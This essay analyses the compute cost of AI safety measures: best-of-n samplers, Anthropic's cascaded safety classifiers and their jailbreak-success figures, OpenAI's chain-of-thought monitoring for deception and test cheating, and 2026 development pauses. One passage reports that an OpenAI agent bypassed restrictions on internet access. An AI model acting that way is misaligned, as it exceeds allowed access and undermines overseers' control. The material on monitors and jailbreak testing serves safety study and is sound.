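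Customers of premium products already pay enough to cover the repeated sampling that a sampler's safety property requires. If such a product drew ten independent answers from a trusted base model and returned the best one, it would cap the density ratio at ten, meaning no answer would be more than ten times as likely as under the base model, and customers would still get what they pay for. But these products sample from heavily trained reasoning models, which the developer would first have to judge safe. The cap also doesn't apply to a product that combines its attempts into a newly written answer.

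GovAI also warns that inference scaling gives richer users more capable AI. Charging for safety by the number of samples drawn would similarly give richer users safer AI. Where the harm would fall on third parties, a customer could also save money by choosing the riskier tier without bearing the risk.

### Anthropic's classifiers

The best-documented case of a safety measure that requires recurring inference compute is a set of classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside Claude. These separate models screen conversations for help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Almost no customer gets a better answer because of them, and they occasionally block a harmless request, so their benefit is almost entirely safety.

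Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computation, and an updated version that reduced both problems. In tests, the updated version cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safety training from 86% to 4.4%. It used 23.7% more compute than running the model without classifiers and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Exstill* (2026), a survey of how developers screen their traffic, reports that Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as part of the AI Safety Level 3 protections in its own safety policy.

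Leike's guess that a 10% tax might be prohibitive therefore looks too pessimistic, at least for a company that has its own policy to follow. But Anthropic clearly did not want to keep the 23.7% overhead permanently. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the overhead and the refusals together "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier system.

Further testing had exposed weaknesses in judging questions and answers separately, so they first switched to one larger classifier that reads both together, which used about 50% more compute than the previous system. They then put a second classifier in front of it that uses about a third as much compute as the larger one. This first stage screens everything and passes on roughly a tenth of the traffic. Per query, the two stages together use 1/3 + 1/10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger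 classifier on everything, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that.

The two-stage design and newer, more efficient models together reduced compute by a factor of 5.4. The updated large classifier accounts for a factor of three, so the two-stage design accounts for less than a factor of two. The largest remaining saving came from probes, which are simple calculations on the internal activations Claude already produces while writing an answer. A probe takes almost no extra compute, and in the final system it screens all traffic.

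The table multiplies these ratios together, starting from the 23.7% overhead. It is rough, because the systems guarded different Claude models.

| System | Cost relative to the first system | Implied overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 1 | 23.7% |
| One large classifier reading both | 1.5 | 36% |
| Cheap classifier first, large one when needed | 0.28 | 6.6% |
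| Probe first, then a probe and a classifier together | 0.04 | 0.9% |

The last figure agrees with the overhead of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The refusal rate also fell, to 0.05% over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Cunningham and colleagues call this a shadow deployment, which normally means a system runs on live traffic without affecting what users see.

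Protection may also have improved, but this is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 per thousand for the previous system. With only one event, the true rate could be as high as 0.024 per thousand, which is above the previous system's rate. Anthropic can at least say that testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the lower-compute system without finding a method that worked on every target question.

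So a commercial developer kept a safety measure that added a double-digit percentage to inference compute, then eliminated most of that overhead. A sampler's overhead is much harder to reduce this way. Anthropic could replace a compute-heavy classifier with a lightweight probe as soon as tests showed that the probe worked, because the classifier came with no guarantee. A replacement for best-of-10 would also have to preserve its guarantee, and the lighter procedures that do so either save perhaps half of the compute or work poorly on long answers.

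### OpenAI's monitoring

*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) measures monitorability, which is how well a second system can predict misbehavior, such as deception or cheating on a test, from what a model writes and does. It found that reading a model's reasoning worked much better than reading only its actions and answers. It also found that models that reasoned for longer, which takes more inference compute, were easier to monitor.

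A developer can therefore choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can reach about the same capability and is easier to monitor, but needs more inference computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation the monitorability tax, but elsewhere in the same post it uses the term for a slight loss of capability when the computation stays the same. Leike's method of converting lost performance into extra computation would put the two on one scale, though OpenAI doesn't give a single percentage for either.

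OpenAI writes that accepting the tax "may become necessary" as it deploys models where more is at stake. Its experiments trained each model only once, tested capability on mathematics, science and programming, and ignored user waiting time. It is also much easier to acknowledge the tax than to accept it. But *Exstill* reports that OpenAI has since added misalignment monitoring to all tool-using inference in the external deployment of Astra, its 2026 flagship, and that OpenAI acknowledges this takes significant compute. Under the tax argument, a safety step that requires extra compute on a whole class of queries at a leading developer should disappear. Without a percentage for the added compute, it is hard to say how serious a counterexample this is.

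OpenAI has also limited its use of another safety step, the Safety Reasoner, a model that thinks through a safety policy before judging a piece of content. According to *Exstill*, this takes so much time and computation that OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide what the Safety Reasoner should check, and sometimes runs it asynchronously to keep answers fast. An asynchronous check can finish after the user has received the answer.

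OpenAI also tested asking a model a follow-up question after it has answered, such as whether it did anything suspicious, and having a monitor read the new reasoning. This improved monitoring, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly. A developer can choose a small share of conversations afterwards and ask only about those, so the extra computation is used only where it is useful. A sampler can't defer its computation in this way, because it has to draw its candidates before the system answers.

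In one of these cases, the safety step added about a quarter to inference compute, and in another it added a significant but unknown amount. None of these cases shows a developer multiplying the compute for all its traffic purely for safety. LaMDA's safety filter comes closest, but Google also used the same candidate replies to improve quality.

### Pauses in 2026

Events in 2026 show how much work leading developers will suspend when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning and a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run. Later that month, OpenAI announced a pause in other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models after one of its agents bypassed restrictions on internet access, Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and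 security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

A simple version of the tax argument would not have predicted these expensive decisions in a fiercely competitive market. But in Leike's terms, they are mostly development and time-to-deployment taxes. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, and the developer has no further expense once the pause ends. The pauses also followed incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had observed themselves. A sampler would require nine extra draws on every query, indefinitely, to prevent a failure that might never have happened.

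Anthropic, however, weakened its standing commitments in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy is close to Christiano's argument, because the developer will accept a delay for safety only while it is far enough ahead.

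The pauses and the withdrawn pledge suggest that developers will make limited sacrifices for safety when the danger is visible, but are reluctant to commit to open-ended ones that rivals needn't match. Anthropic's later pause shows that a developer can drop a pledge and still act. But per-query sampling would require an ongoing commitment, which is closer to the pledge than to a pause. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra is the best evidence against this reading, since it continues for as long as customers use the tools.

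### What the rules require

A rule requiring every developer to use the same procedure would remove the competitive disadvantage. GovAI's report describes three rules that instead use training computation to decide which developers or models they cover. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A rescinded American executive order required reports on models above 10^26, and a California law uses both a computation threshold and a revenue threshold to decide which developers must meet its transparency requirements. None of these thresholds governs how a system chooses its answers.

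A developer could also replace a sampler with a policy trained on its selected outputs without coming noticeably closer to any training-compute threshold. Best-of-n adds no training compute, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning added only 0.25% in the earlier comparison with GPT-3.

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, and its main points don't specify how developers should run their models. An auditor could ask why a developer stopped using a sampler, but the developer could answer with test results for the trained policy.

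Legislators who wanted to require sampling could write a fairly precise rule that a system must draw ten answers from a registered base model and return one of them. An inspector could pick logged queries at random, recompute the probabilities of the candidates under the registered model, and check that the system had returned one of them unchanged. This is easier to verify than a duty to be safe. But the rule would freeze the base model while newer models were becoming much cheaper to run, and someone would have to decide which base models deserved registration. It would also leave the international problem Christiano describes, because customers could buy from a developer in a country without the rule.

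### One percent and 900 percent

The word "tax" is used for costs that differ by a factor of nearly a thousand. The table applies several of these costs to the $2.38 billion that Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.29 billion. The calculation assumes that serving costs rise in proportion to computation and that demand stays the same.

| Step applied to every query | Extra computation | Extra cost over six months |
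|---|---|---|
| Newer classifiers | 1% | $24 million |
| First classifiers | 23.7% | $560 million |
| Checking one draw against the base model | 75% | $1.8 billion |
| Best-of-10 with a shared long prompt | 300% | $7.1 billion |
| Best-of-10 without shared prompts | 900% | $21.4 billion |

A company can absorb the first of these costs without worrying its investors. The last exceeds Anthropic's revenue. Even the shared-prompt version would raise serving costs to 58% of revenue, before any spending on research or training.

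A developer in Anthropic's position is unlikely to apply best-of-10 to all its traffic voluntarily, but it could reserve it for dangerous queries. If one query in a thousand were dangerous, this would add at most 0.9% to computation, about as much as the newer classifiers add. Anthropic's experience with cascades suggests that dangerous queries could be found with little computation, since a lightweight first stage can be allowed many false alarms when an alarm leads only to a more careful answer.

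Liability could support a larger share. In the earlier example, the customer faces one failure in 10,000 answers from the trained policy and one in 100,000 from the sampler. If the seller had to pay $10,000 for each failure, it would owe an average of $1 per answer with the trained policy and ten cents with the sampler, so nine cents of extra computation would save it 90 cents in damages. The seller knows which procedure it runs, and liability would give it a reason to choose the sampler. This works for failures that someone can trace to the answer and put a price on, but it does much less for a catastrophe whose damages exceed what the company could pay.

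Sampling should also last longer where rivals have trouble training a substitute, as with the grid operator's fifty unusual questions a year. A competitor offering the same advice at a tenth of the price would save the operator only a few thousand dollars a year, much less than a blackout would cost.

Expensive safety steps may be easiest to keep in AI systems that don't compete in a market. Leike argues that systems doing alignment research can bear taxes that would make a commercial product uncompetitive, because their results don't have to be cheaper than anyone else's. In his example, the alignment research for each new generation of AI initially costs 1% of what it costs to develop that generation. A 1,000% tax would raise this to 11%, and by the same arithmetic the 900% tax for best-of-10 would raise it to 10%. Leike suggests that even a hundredfold cost might be acceptable in some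 circumstances, although the research would then cost as much as developing the model. He also warns that the taxes can compound if each generation of safe systems has to do the safety work for the next.
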